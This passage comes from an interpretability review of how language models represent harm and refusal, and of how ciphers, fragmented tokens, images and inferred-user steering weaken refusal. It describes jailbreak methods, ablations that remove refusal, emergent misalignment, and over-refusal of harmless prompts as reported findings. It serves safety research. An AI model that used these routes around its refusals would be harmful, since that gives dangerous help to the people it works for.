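A more serious problem is that every ciphered prompt in the benchmark was harmful, so a probe that flagged plain harmful requests and all ciphered text would have scored perfectly. The jump after adding one cipher family could mean that the probe learned a more general signal of harm, as the researchers believe, but it could equally mean that the probe learned to recognize ciphers. Testing the probe on harmless ciphered requests would distinguish the two explanations, much as harmless requests on dangerous topics help show whether a plain-text probe detects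 harm or only the topic.

The same doubt applies to the study's claim that the model represents harm along many directions. The researchers fitted a probe and removed its direction from the activations, then repeated this hundreds of times. The first 100 probes had nearly perfect AUROCs, and later ones did better than chance until around the 300th. Many of those directions could reflect the cipher instead of the harm. Steering along some of them also made the model comply with a harmful request, whereas adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction caused refusals. The probes may have partly learned to detect the compliance that fine-tuning had produced.

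Two studies from 2026 found that plain-text probes can transfer. According to *Trojan-Speak* (2026), a probe trained on plain text had an AUROC of 0.27 to 0.46 on ciphered text when the model couldn't decode it, and 0.97 to 0.99 after the model had been trained to decode it. The text and the probe were the same in both conditions, so the improvement must have come from the change in the model. The lowest score is well below 0.5, which suggests that some surface property of the cipher still pushed the probe in the wrong direction.

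He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, likewise applied probes from the original models to copies fine-tuned to use character-level ciphers. The probes achieved an AUROC of about 0.99. They combined activations from all layers and averaged scores across several text segments, so they could detect a signal that a single token at a single layer might lack.

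The conflict with the 2025 study may come largely from the use of different measures. That study reported accuracy, which depends on the cutoff, while the later studies reported AUROC, which can stay high even when a cipher lowers every score. Differences in training data may matter too. One of He and colleagues' training sets included attacks that disguise the text of the answer, so some of their probes may already have learned from altered text.

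All three studies used models fine-tuned to use a cipher, so they provide little evidence about ciphers that a model learned in pretraining and decodes poorly. To study those, an investigator would need to train a probe on harmful and harmless requests in one cipher and test it on both kinds in another.

### How models rebuild words from fragments

Fragmented text still contains the original letters in order, but the tokenizer divides them differently. An inserted space or an unusual capital can replace one familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. The model must then recover the word from its parts, which is called detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes this as a core process in language models, because ordinary text contains many multi-token words. *Defragmenting Language Models* adds that models tend to represent progressively longer beginnings of a word before they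 represent the whole word.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in Llama 2 7B. They took English words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole and fed them to the model in two pieces. Their measure of success, canonicity, compares the activation at the last piece with the activation for the whole word, two layers before the end of the model's n layers in their numbering:

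$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\left(h_{n-2}^{\text{split}},\, h_{n-2}^{\text{whole}}\right)$$

For the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token matched the one it gave for the whole word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the lowest fifth. The position of the cut matters a great deal. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" hardly changed the model's predictions, but when the word was split into "advance" and "d", the model continued as if "d" were the start of a new word.

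To find where the model combines the pieces, they copied activations from a run with a successful split into a run with a failed split that ended in the same piece. Before copying, similarity to the successful run's word was about 0.43 in the failed run and 0.95 in the successful run. Copying only the attention output of the model's second layer closed 53 percent of that gap, raising the similarity to about 0.71. When the two splits began with the same piece instead, copying the attention output closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53 percent. Attention evidently brings information about the first piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two.

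Longer words take a few more layers. For words split into six pieces, the activation at the last piece held most of the necessary information by layer 6 of 32. The same two steps appeared in 12 models, although models with an older way of encoding token positions needed five to ten layers.

A probe could predict early on whether the process would succeed. In Llama 2, its AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in natural sentences. These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because the researchers compared only the most and least successful fifths. They also excluded words that always take several tokens, since those have no whole-word activation to compare with. This probably ruled out many technical terms and names of drugs or chemicals.

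Still, a probe of this kind could help begin a diagnosis by checking whether the model rebuilt the key word in a harmful request. If the probe suggests it didn't, later layers may have had no clear topic to process. If the probe suggests it did, the investigator can look for the harm signal at the end of the message. Busigin and Pinter didn't test harmful requests, so no one yet knows how well this would work.

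### Fragmented words and the refusal signal

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, from July 2026, measured the other end of the process. For the first token of the answer, the researchers compared the model's raw scores, or logits, for words that typically open a refusal with those for words that open a compliant answer:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{r \in \text{refusal words}} \text{logit}(r) \;-\; \max_{a \in \text{compliance words}} \text{logit}(a)$$

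A positive gap favors refusal. In five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the layers that pushed toward refusal were concentrated in roughly the last 30 percent of the model. The contributions of all the layers added up to 65 to 87 percent of the gap, so the method misses some interactions between layers.

Fragmentation seems to disrupt processing before the layers that push toward refusal. The researchers copied activations at the final token from the unfragmented version of a prompt into the fragmented one, one layer at a time. In four of the five models, the largest improvement came before those refusal layers. In Mistral 7B, for example, it came at layer 9 of 32. With only 20 prompts per model, the uncertainty was about 20 percentage points either way, so the exact layers are unreliable. But the result suggests that fragmentation disturbs something the refusal layers depend on.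 That could be the harm signal, the meaning of the word or both, and a measure based on refusal words can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The paper's explanation is that models understand fragmented requests but never learned to refuse them. Part of the evidence is a word-completion test with 20 fragmented safety-related words. The share of words identified ranged from 30 percent for Gemma 3 4B to 60 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers didn't measure how often a model would succeed by guessing. Even if none of the correct answers were guesses, every model missed at least 40 percent of the words, and identifying a word is easier than understanding a request that contains it.

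The answers are better evidence that the model understood the requests. Among 167 fragmented prompts where the gap had turned negative, an automated judge rated 48 percent of the answers as fully or partly harmful. A model can't give relevant harmful help without using the meaning of the request at some point. But the model might have recovered that meaning only while writing its answer, as Haiku did. Harm scores at the last user token and during the answer would distinguish late recognition from an action failure, but the study measured neither.

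The second part of the explanation concerns training data. The researchers scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. In a check, their scanner caught nearly all heavily altered text but as little as 30 percent of lightly altered text. The five models' developers don't publish all their safety data, so the scan shows only that such prompts are rare in public datasets.

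Adding the missing examples to the training data did not fully solve the problem, which suggests that their absence was not the only cause. The researchers fragmented half of the harmful prompts in a training set, paired them with refusals and fine-tuned the models. Harmful answers became less common in three of the five models, but the models also refused many more harmless requests. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 6 to 67 percent in Gemma 3 4B and from 11 to 30 percent in Mistral 7B. DPO caused no such increase but did not protect reliably against harmful answers.

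The model's harm signal may be too weak in fragmented text to support selective refusal. A poor training recipe could also explain this result, since the researchers updated only a small set of added parameters. A fairer training set would include harmless fragmented prompts with helpful answers. If the model's activations already separated harmful fragments from harmless ones before training, the model should be able to learn to refuse only the harmful ones.

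## Testing whether kinds of harm share one refusal mechanism

A request in plain English can still fall outside a model's safety training if it involves a kind of harm missing from the training data. Developers can't list every kind in advance, so they rely on refusals carrying over from harms with training examples, such as fraud and violence, to harms without them. Whether this works depends on how much the model uses the same internal mechanisms for different kinds of harm. The overlap could vary by stage. For example, a model might recognize fraud and violence in different ways, refuse both through the same direction in its activations, and use many of the same weights to write the harmful answer when it doesn't refuse.

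### Recognizing different kinds of harm

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category in CatQA, a set of harmful questions sorted by type. They took harmfulness directions from the last user token and refusal directions from the last closing token. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories. For the same category's refusal direction, the average similarity with the other refusal directions was 0.89. They conclude that models represent harm in a more fine-grained way than refusal.

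Much of this difference could come from topic, because violence and fraud are different subjects and their directions would differ even if the model represented the harm identically. The choice of token matters too. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations vary along fewer dimensions where a model commits to a reply, so almost any two directions might look more alike at the closing token. Computing directions for pairs of harmless topics, such as cooking and sports, at both tokens would show how much of the gap is unrelated to harm.

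Zhao and colleagues also used steering in their reply-inversion test, where they subtracted each category's harmfulness direction from requests in a single category. The direction from the matching category worked best. This is better evidence that the category-specific part matters, although subtracting the matching direction may also remove information about the request's topic.

If the similarities do reflect harm, they allow a rough prediction for a category that a probe has never seen. Suppose that a probe trained on the new category would have an AUROC of 0.95. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for rotated directions, a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the right one keeps 60 percent of the separation, which gives an AUROC of about 0.84. Training on more categories helps because averaging their directions partly cancels what is specific to each. If all the directions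 have the same length and every pair has similarity c, the average of k directions has this similarity to a new one:

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

With c = 0.6 and six categories, the similarity is 0.73 and the AUROC rises to about 0.89. Adding more categories never raises the similarity above √c, or 0.77, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90. A probe should therefore recognize a new kind of harm fairly well, but slightly less well than the kinds it was trained on. Researchers can check this by leaving each category out of training in turn, testing the probe on that category, and comparing its performance with that of a probe trained on the category. The harmless prompts need to cover the same topics as the harmful ones.

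### Category differences before and after training

Maruyama and Pace followed seven categories of harm through the training of OLMo 3 7B, using 39 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the start of pretraining to the final chat version. The harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. At each checkpoint, they computed a difference of means at layer 15 for every category.

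The seven directions never merged into one. Those for violence, financial crime, nonviolent crime and drugs stayed close together throughout, while the one for privacy violations remained the furthest from the rest. Those for hate speech and discrimination fell in between. Most of the rearrangement happened in the first 100,000 steps of pretraining. The privacy and hate speech directions moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction around the start of supervised fine-tuning.

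Some of this arrangement was already visible at step 0, before the model had learned anything. That part must have come from the prompts' wording, which affects activations even in a network with random weights. The probes' AUROC was also above about 0.9 near the start. When a language model paraphrased the test prompts, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Privacy may therefore be separate from the other kinds of harm because people phrase privacy requests differently, but Maruyama and Pace leave that question open.

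An untrained checkpoint is a useful baseline. If two categories are as similar at step 0 as they are in the finished model, their similarity is weak evidence that the model learned to treat them alike. Steering is more informative than geometry. Steering the final chat model with harmfulness directions from about step 100,000 onward changed its refusal rate modestly but predictably, whereas the earliest directions mostly made the model incoherent or had no reliable effect.

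Together with Arditi and colleagues' results from pretrained models, this suggests that a model might recognize a kind of harm that was absent from its safety data. The evidence is preliminary. Maruyama and Pace present their work as exploratory, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected their post under its rule against text written with language models.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 sets of prompts, some harmful and others that a model should decline because they are incomplete, ask for something it can't do, or treat it as a person. Another set contained harmless prompts that sound harmful. For each set, the researchers computed a direction in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 harmless ones.

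In Gemma, the directions for two sets typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Chance differences between small samples can't explain such low values, because directions computed from different samples of the same kind had average similarities above 0.95. But the low values mostly come from comparing harm with other reasons to decline. The table shows how similar each direction was to the one for help with crime, and how many previously refused requests Gemma still refused after the researchers ablated a single direction derived from harmful prompts.

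| Kind of request | Similarity to the crime direction | Still refused after ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 1.00 | 0 |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.80 | 6 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.57 | 45 |
| Tasks the model can't do | 0.48 | 45 |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.41 | 45 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 34 |

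Gemma's refusals of different kinds of harmful requests therefore depend on much the same direction, while its refusals for other reasons depend only partly on that direction. With 47 prompts in each row, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the upper and lower halves of the table is too large to be due to chance.

Another of the paper's experiments seems to suggest instead that each kind of refusal has its own mechanism, but its results don't establish this. The researchers ablated the 11 directions one at a time and tested each on a mixture of all the sets. In Gemma, none of them removed more than 14.1 percent of refusals. The hate speech direction removed only 0.6 percent even among the sets concerned with harm, and a direction that doesn't remove refusals of its own kind can't be used to test whether other kinds have separate mechanisms.

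The choice of prompts seems to have mattered more than the kind of refusal. Of two directions computed from the same dataset, WildGuardMix, one removed 1.8 percent of refusals in Gemma and the other removed 75.8 percent. According to the paper's summary, a direction built from an even mixture of all 11 sets removed 70 to 87 percent of refusals in the three models, but in the detailed results those figures belong to directions built in other ways. Evenly mixed directions built from three prompts per set removed an average of only 35 to 46 percent. As with languages, a direction that fails to transfer may just be a poor estimate.

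### Why steering hides the differences

When the researchers added the directions instead of removing them, nearly all had the same effect. At the highest strength, 10 of the 11 directions made each model refuse at least 88 percent of the prompts it should decline and at least 85 percent of harmless ones. The exception, the direction for incomplete requests, was weaker in Llama and Qwen. The paper describes this as a single control knob for refusal.

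The directions do differ in how strongly they cause refusal, but the difference is hidden when the model refuses nearly everything. At a lower strength in Gemma, the directions for harm made the model refuse 96 to 100 percent of harmless prompts, while the directions for incomplete requests and the other non-harm reasons made it refuse only 47 to 71 percent.

The directions also change the reason the model gives for refusing. When Gemma was steered with the direction for being treated as a person and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it is an AI and can't act in the real world. An automated judge found this kind of reason in all 25 refusals produced with that direction. Steering with the crime direction led to refusals on safety grounds 88 percent of the time. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where several non-harm directions also produced mostly refusals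 on safety grounds.

A small example shows how different directions can have the same effect. Suppose that an activation holds three numbers, and that later layers make the model refuse whenever the first exceeds 1.5. The second number makes a refusal mention harm, and the third makes it mention the model's limitations. Harmless prompts average (0, 0, 0), harmful requests average (3, 4, 0), and requests for something the model can't do average (3, 0, 4). These averages are also the two directions, because subtracting zeros changes nothing. Their cosine similarity is

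$$\frac{3\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 4}{5\cdot 5} = 0.36$$

which is an angle of about 69 degrees. Yet adding either direction to a harmless prompt raises the first number to 3, so the model refuses either way and only the stated reason differs.

Ablation gives different results because it removes everything along a direction, including the part unrelated to the decision. The table shows how much of the first number remains.

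| Direction removed | Harmful request | Request for something the model can't do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (refuses) | 3 (refuses) |
| Harm | 0 (answers) | 1.92 (refuses) |
| Inability | 1.92 (refuses) | 0 (answers) |
| Average of the two | 0 (answers) | 0 (answers) |

The model has a single threshold for refusing, yet removing the harm direction stops only harm refusals, much as in Gemma. Removing the average of the two directions, (3, 2, 2), stops both kinds because the components specific to each kind are smaller in the average. Selective ablation can therefore succeed even when refusals share one mechanism, just as steering can produce similar effects when there are several.

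The paper used sparse autoencoder features to look for the shared part. For each of the 11 sets, it ranked Gemma's 16,384 features at a given layer by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered harmless ones. Of the top 1,000 features in each list, 878 to 893 appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. This overlap may be inflated, because each activation at layer 20 has only about 91 active features. Many of the top 1,000 may therefore have shown little or no difference between the two kinds of request, and ties sorted in the same order would add to the overlap. Steering with just the top ten features of each set also raised refusal, which is better evidence that these features matter.

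To test whether the directions reflect only topics, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the subject but change the reason for declining. Rewriting harmful requests as ones the model couldn't carry out raised the number of steered refusals that cited the model's limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the other five rewrites changed the reason in only 4 to 7 more cases, and two had no such effect. The directions probably encode both the topic and the reason for declining.

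### Refusing harm and refusing to discuss itself

In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt is. Gemma 2 9B refuses or deflects both. At layer 20, linear classifiers that separated each kind from neutral questions gave two directions about 75 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.252).

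That angle may exaggerate the difference. Each direction was fitted to only ten prompts of each kind, and each activation has 3,584 dimensions, so the prompts could have been separated perfectly by many different directions. The classifier's harm direction was 47 degrees from the difference of means for the same prompts. Fitting the harm direction again on a second sample of harmful prompts would show how far apart two directions for the same kind of refusal can be.

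The selective ablation is more informative. Khindkar and Povarova removed 250 autoencoder features associated with each kind of request, rather than the directions themselves.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused (%) | Questions about the model refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Related to harm | 55 | 100 |
| Related to the model itself | 95 | 35 |

Removing random features had no effect. But these percentages come from a program that searches for typical refusal phrases, and many of the lost refusals were only changes in wording. When a language model judged the answers, Gemma's formal refusals to discuss itself fell only from 65 to 40 percent, while softer deflections rose from 35 to 50 percent. The increase in how much Gemma disclosed was too small to distinguish from zero. Compliance with harmful requests clearly increased, although formal refusals of these requests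 fell only to 70 percent by this measure. The test used no more than 20 prompts of each kind.

Khindkar and Povarova think two separate circuits explain their results better than two detectors feeding one refusal mechanism, because the features mattered at different depths. Removing harm features at layer 9 had almost no effect on responses to harmful requests, while removing features related to the model itself already had some effect there. But at layer 31, removing harm features also weakened refusals to discuss the model. That fits two detectors whose signals meet in later layers at least as well as it fits two separate circuits.

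They also added the harm direction to questions about the model. Gemma still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but the rate of words and phrases associated with harmful content rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Random vectors of the same size gave a rate of at most 2.16. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect on wording. The harm direction evidently influences some of the wording of a refusal as well as signaling the model to refuse.

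The most useful result for a new kind of harm is that a single ablation left Gemma with a low refusal rate across harm categories. If the model detects the new harm, it probably needs only a connection to the existing refusal mechanism, not a new one. To test this, a researcher could ablate a direction computed from other harms, as in the language transfer tests, and see whether the model stops refusing requests in the new category. For requests the model already answers, the researcher could add a harmfulness direction at the user's tokens and see whether the stronger harm signal leads to refusal.

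### Weights that help produce harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* examined what happens after refusal fails. The researchers removed individual weights, the fixed numbers that a model learns in training, from Llama 3.1 8B and from Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. They first collected harmful answers from a jailbroken version of each model. Then they estimated how much each weight W helped to produce those answers:

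$$I(W) = W \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

Here L is the model's loss on the harmful answer, so a lower loss means the answer is more probable. Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I(W). If W is 2 and the gradient is −0.3, I(W) is −0.6, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.6. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

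Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, greatly reduced harmful answers under several jailbreaks. The model kept most of its general abilities, with the largest losses in following instructions. Removing the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect.

To test whether kinds of harm share these weights, the researchers chose the weights using one category and measured harmful answers in another. They excluded prompts that fit both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data when testing malware weights on privacy. Weights chosen using malware also mattered for hate speech, physical harm and adult content, and nearly every other pair of categories gave a similar result. More frequent refusals alone can't explain the drop in harmful answers, because the models had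 little chance to refuse after the researchers disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a compliant answer.

The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so pruning left the underlying knowledge in place. The paper claims that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient, since the model also needs its general language abilities.

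The weights could help the model either produce harmful content in general or comply with requests that it has learned to refuse. Two further results fit the second possibility. The weights were easier to separate from ordinary abilities in models that had undergone safety training than in their pretrained versions. Pruned models also became more reluctant to answer harmless financial questions, which are close to subjects that models learn to refuse.

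This matters for a category that safety training omitted. If safety training is what makes harmful answers depend on a small set of weights, answers in an omitted category may not depend on that set, and pruning it would protect against them less well. The transfer between malware and hate speech doesn't show whether pruning would work for an omitted category, because developers probably train models to refuse both.

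A shared refusal mechanism can also spread damage from one kind of harm to others. In emergent misalignment, training a model to misbehave in one narrow area makes it misbehave in others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may happen because fine-tuning changes a refusal representation that many categories of harm share. In the pruning study, removing weights linked to misalignment from one narrow area before fine-tuning on another usually reduced the wider misbehavior that the fine-tuning caused. This offers some support for a shared cause, though in weights rather than refusal directions.

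### Withholding a category from safety training

None of these experiments used a category known to be absent from a model's safety training. Researchers could run such a test with a model such as OLMo, whose pretrained checkpoints are public. They would give two copies the same safety training, except that one copy's data would replace privacy violations with an equal amount of data from other categories. As in the pruning study, they would also have to remove prompts that combine privacy with another harm. They could then test both copies on harmful and harmless privacy requests with similar wording.

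| Measurement in the copy trained without privacy examples | Result if the stage is shared | Result if it is specific to the category |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scores from a probe trained on other categories | Harmful privacy requests score higher than harmless ones | The scores overlap, although a probe trained on privacy separates them |
| Refusal of privacy requests with high harm scores | The model usually refuses | The model usually answers |
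| Harmful privacy answers after pruning weights found from other categories | They become much rarer | They change little |

The experiment needs the second copy for comparison because privacy requests may be harder to recognize or refuse even with training. Privacy is also a hard test, since its direction was the furthest from the others in OLMo. Repeating the experiment with violence, which was close to the general harm direction, would show whether the similarity between directions predicts how much refusal a model loses when its training omits a category.

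## Measuring how images, personas and long conversations shift activations

The context of a harmful request can change while its language, wording and kind of harm stay the same. The user may attach a picture, tell the model to play a character, or make the request after a long conversation. If the model then stops refusing, one explanation is that the context moved its activations out of the region where training connected harm with refusal.

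Any unusual input moves activations, so a large distance from ordinary prompts explains little. A test has to isolate the part of the movement that matters for safety. If m is the change that the context causes in an activation and ŝ is a harmfulness direction of length 1, then

$$m = (m \cdot \hat s)\,\hat s + m_{\text{rest}}$$

If the first part causes the failure, reversing it alone should restore refusal, and reversing the rest should not. The test also needs harmless requests in the same context. Suppose a model refuses any request with a harm score above 1.5, and the average scores are as follows.

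| Setting | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Context that shifts every score | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| Context that weakens the harm signal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Harmful requests lose 2 points in both contexts, and the model stops refusing them. In the first context, which resembles the downward shifts in some low-resource languages, adding 2 to every score restores the original behavior. In the second, adding 2 gives averages of 3 and 2, so the model would refuse harmless requests too. A researcher who measured only harmful requests couldn't tell the two contexts apart.

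### Pictures that make harmful requests look safe

A vision-language model turns a picture into tokens and passes them to a language model along with the text. Developers usually start from a language model that already refuses harmful text requests. A user can move the harmful part of a request into the picture, for example by asking how to make "this product" and attaching a photo of a weapon.

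Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied this in LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. (This is a different Zou group from the one that earlier measured harmfulness in text models.) They paired each request that included a picture with a text-only version that replaced the picture with a caption, then trained linear probes on the last token's activations. The table gives the probes' approximate accuracy in the middle layers.

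| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 90 |
| Text | Pictures with text | 60 |
| Pictures with text | Pictures with text | 65 |

The text-trained probe labeled about 95 percent of the safe picture requests as safe, but also about 70 percent of the unsafe ones. Zou and colleagues conclude that pictures shift activations toward the safe side. The last row suggests that the harm signal was also weak, at least in a form that a linear probe can read from the last token. A new probe trained on picture requests was only 65 percent accurate, whereas it should have been about as accurate as the text probe was on text if pictures only shifted the scores.

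The researchers then compared the average shift with the direction from unsafe to safe text. The cosine similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. However, as in the comparisons across languages, this difference at the last token may only reflect whether the model was about to refuse. Blank pictures also shifted activations toward the safe side, so the shift doesn't depend entirely on what a picture shows.

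### What the correction restores

Zou and colleagues' correction, ShiftDC, reverses only the safety-relevant part of the shift. The model first writes a caption for the picture and processes the request again with the caption in its place. If x is the activation with the picture and x_caption the one with the caption, the corrected activation is

$$\hat x = x - \big((x - x_{\text{caption}})\cdot \hat s\big)\,\hat s$$

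If the picture version has a harm score of 1 and the caption version has a score of 3, the formula adds 2 to the picture's score, bringing it to 3. The correction therefore replaces the picture's harm score with the caption's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

If refusal returns, the low harm score probably helped cause the failure. But the restored signal comes from text, so this doesn't show that the model had recognized the harm in the picture. The substitution also at least partly explains why safe and unsafe picture requests became separable after the correction.

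The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 7B answered harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a test set that presents each request in several formats. The model answered 49.2 percent of the text-only versions.

| Format of the picture | Answered without correction (%) | Answered with correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated illustration | 45.4 | 38.0 |
| Harmful words drawn as an image | 69.3 | 39.7 |
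| Both | 70.5 | 43.6 |

LLaVA did not answer more often with illustrations than with text, and neither did two of the other four models. Most of the added risk came from harmful words drawn as images. On FigStep, another benchmark that uses drawn words, the correction cut the attack success rate for LLaVA from 62.4 to 8.5 percent. But the researchers counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so some of the answers may have been useless.

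The correction barely affected ordinary use. LLaVA scored 30.4 on MM-Vet, a test of visual reasoning, compared with 30.5 before the correction. An earlier defense that replaces pictures with captions lowered the score to 25.4. When asked to judge ordinary requests, the corrected models wrongly called them unsafe at most 1.6 percentage points more often than before. These requests were easy to recognize as harmless, and a harmless question about a photo of a kitchen knife would be a harder test.

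### Pictures that make a model stricter

A blank image can also make models refuse more often. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same white image to every request and compared the answers with those to the text alone. On harmless requests that sound harmful, the refusal rate rose from 12 to 63 percent in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12 to 46 percent in GPT-4o mini and from 11 to 34 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear change. On plainly neutral instructions, the refusal rate rose by no more than 2 percentage points in all of these four models except Flash-Lite.

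Among open models, the blank image made Qwen3-VL 8B stricter by about 30 points but made Pixtral 12B less safe. Pixtral gave harmful answers to 81 percent of harmful requests, up from 48 percent. Neither the image's content nor the risk of the request can explain such different effects.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether longer input was responsible. In Qwen3-VL, padding the request with about 2,300 tokens of neutral text left refusals of harmless requests at 54 percent, while a blank image of the same token length raised them to 86 percent. In Flash-Lite, the refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one. The study measured only answers, so it can't show whether the images changed the harm score, the refusal signal or something else. It does show that a shift found in LLaVA can't explain how images affect refusal in general.

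Activations in newer models don't always follow the LLaVA pattern either. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed refusal directions from text and measured how closely activations aligned with them when models captioned images. In Gemma 3 4B, activations aligned strongly with the refusal directions for both safe and unsafe images.

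This doesn't necessarily contradict Zou and colleagues, because the two groups used different reference points. Zou and colleagues measured movement away from a captioned version of the same request, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measured alignment from the zero point of activation space. Raw alignment also explains little of Gemma's behavior. Gemma refused to caption 0.1 percent of safe images and 18.2 percent of unsafe ones, although activations for both kinds appeared to point toward refusal.

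D'Incà and colleagues dealt with the misalignment by subtracting the average activation on plain, randomly colored images. For example, if unsafe images average 12 along the refusal direction, safe images 10 and colored images 10.5, the subtraction changes the unsafe average to 1.5 and the safe average to −0.5. The gap is still 2, but zero now falls between the groups. They report that separation improved, but they measured separation with cosine similarity, which depends on an activation's length as well as its position along the direction. At least part of the improvement could come from the subtraction making activations shorter.

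Their method, MARS, then pushes an activation further toward refusal if its recentered projection is positive and leaves it alone otherwise. Across five models, refusals of unsafe images rose from 0.2–22.9 percent to 43.3–78.5 percent, while refusals of safe images rose from at most 0.5 percent to 0.6–10.3 percent. Without recentering, Molmo2 8B refused 99.2 percent of safe images, compared with 7.3 percent with it. The method also worked on video, raising Qwen3-VL 8B's refusals from 28.8 to 88.2 percent on a set of unsafe clips with harmless-sounding prompts.

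Four models kept their accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam questions with images, but Qwen3.5 9B's fell from 50.8 to 38.2 percent.

These results suggest that the newer models carry a usable safety signal from images, since a method that acts on that signal can make them refuse selectively. Their failures to refuse therefore look more like failures to act on the signal than LLaVA's do. But MARS amplifies the refusal signal rather than undoing the shift, so its success doesn't show that the shift caused the original failures.

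Random directions would help rule out general disruption. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) used them in a study of a different kind of refusal, in which models decline questions that a picture can't answer. It also included a harmless picture-description task and directions computed from shuffled labels.

### What the model infers about the user

Text can also change the context, for instance by suggesting who is asking. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Llama 2 13B answers harmful requests more readily for some users than for others. Another model reworded harmful requests to make the harm less obvious, and Llama 2 answered 39 percent of the reworded versions.

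They computed a vector for each type of user from yes-or-no questions about that user's traits, subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other. Subtracting the vector for a selfish user at layer 13 of 40 raised the response rate to about 52 percent. Describing the user in words worked less well. Among the favorable descriptions, only that of a curious user clearly raised the rate, perhaps because the model gives little weight to what users claim about themselves.

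About a tenth of the requests became harmless when reworded, and these served as a small control group. Steering mainly changed the responses to harmful requests, so its effect was not just a general change in willingness to answer. Written descriptions tended to increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

The inferred user may change how the model interprets a request, or the selfish-user vector may act on refusal directly. At layer 13, this vector was nearly the same as the researchers' own refusal vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.88. Some of that similarity probably came from the shared yes-or-no format, since vectors for "yes" answers resembled one another even when their meanings differed.

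Ghandeharioun and colleagues favor the first explanation. They inserted steered activations into a new prompt and asked the model to describe the user's motives. After they subtracted the selfish-user vector, the model described harmful requests as creative projects or thought experiments. But the inserted activations contained the steering vector, and the same vector changed the description even when the original text was only "They are likely to". The model may have been describing the vector instead of reinterpreting the request. A more direct test would be to read a harm score for the same request with different users, without steering.

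The paper also reports that changing what the model inferred about the user worked better than changing refusal directly. This comparison applies only to the paper's own refusal vector. Subtracting that vector raised the response rate to about 42 percent, while Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction had much larger effects on Llama 2 models.

### A boundary around harmful prompts

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, tried to define the region of activations where refusal works. They collected activations for 32,507 prompts in Vicuna 7B and projected them onto two-dimensional maps. Ordinary harmful prompts formed a cluster, and successful jailbreaks mostly fell outside it, especially in the early and middle layers. They propose that refusal works inside a closed boundary around this cluster and weakens in every direction beyond it.

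Gao and colleagues' large sample exposed a weakness in earlier work. With 100 prompts of each type, most jailbreaks seemed to fall on the harmless side of a straight boundary. With 5,000 of each, about half of the jailbreaks fell with the harmful prompts. Gao and colleagues also conclude that in most layers, no straight boundary separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their two-dimensional maps are weak evidence for this, because groups that overlap in two dimensions can be separable in thousands.

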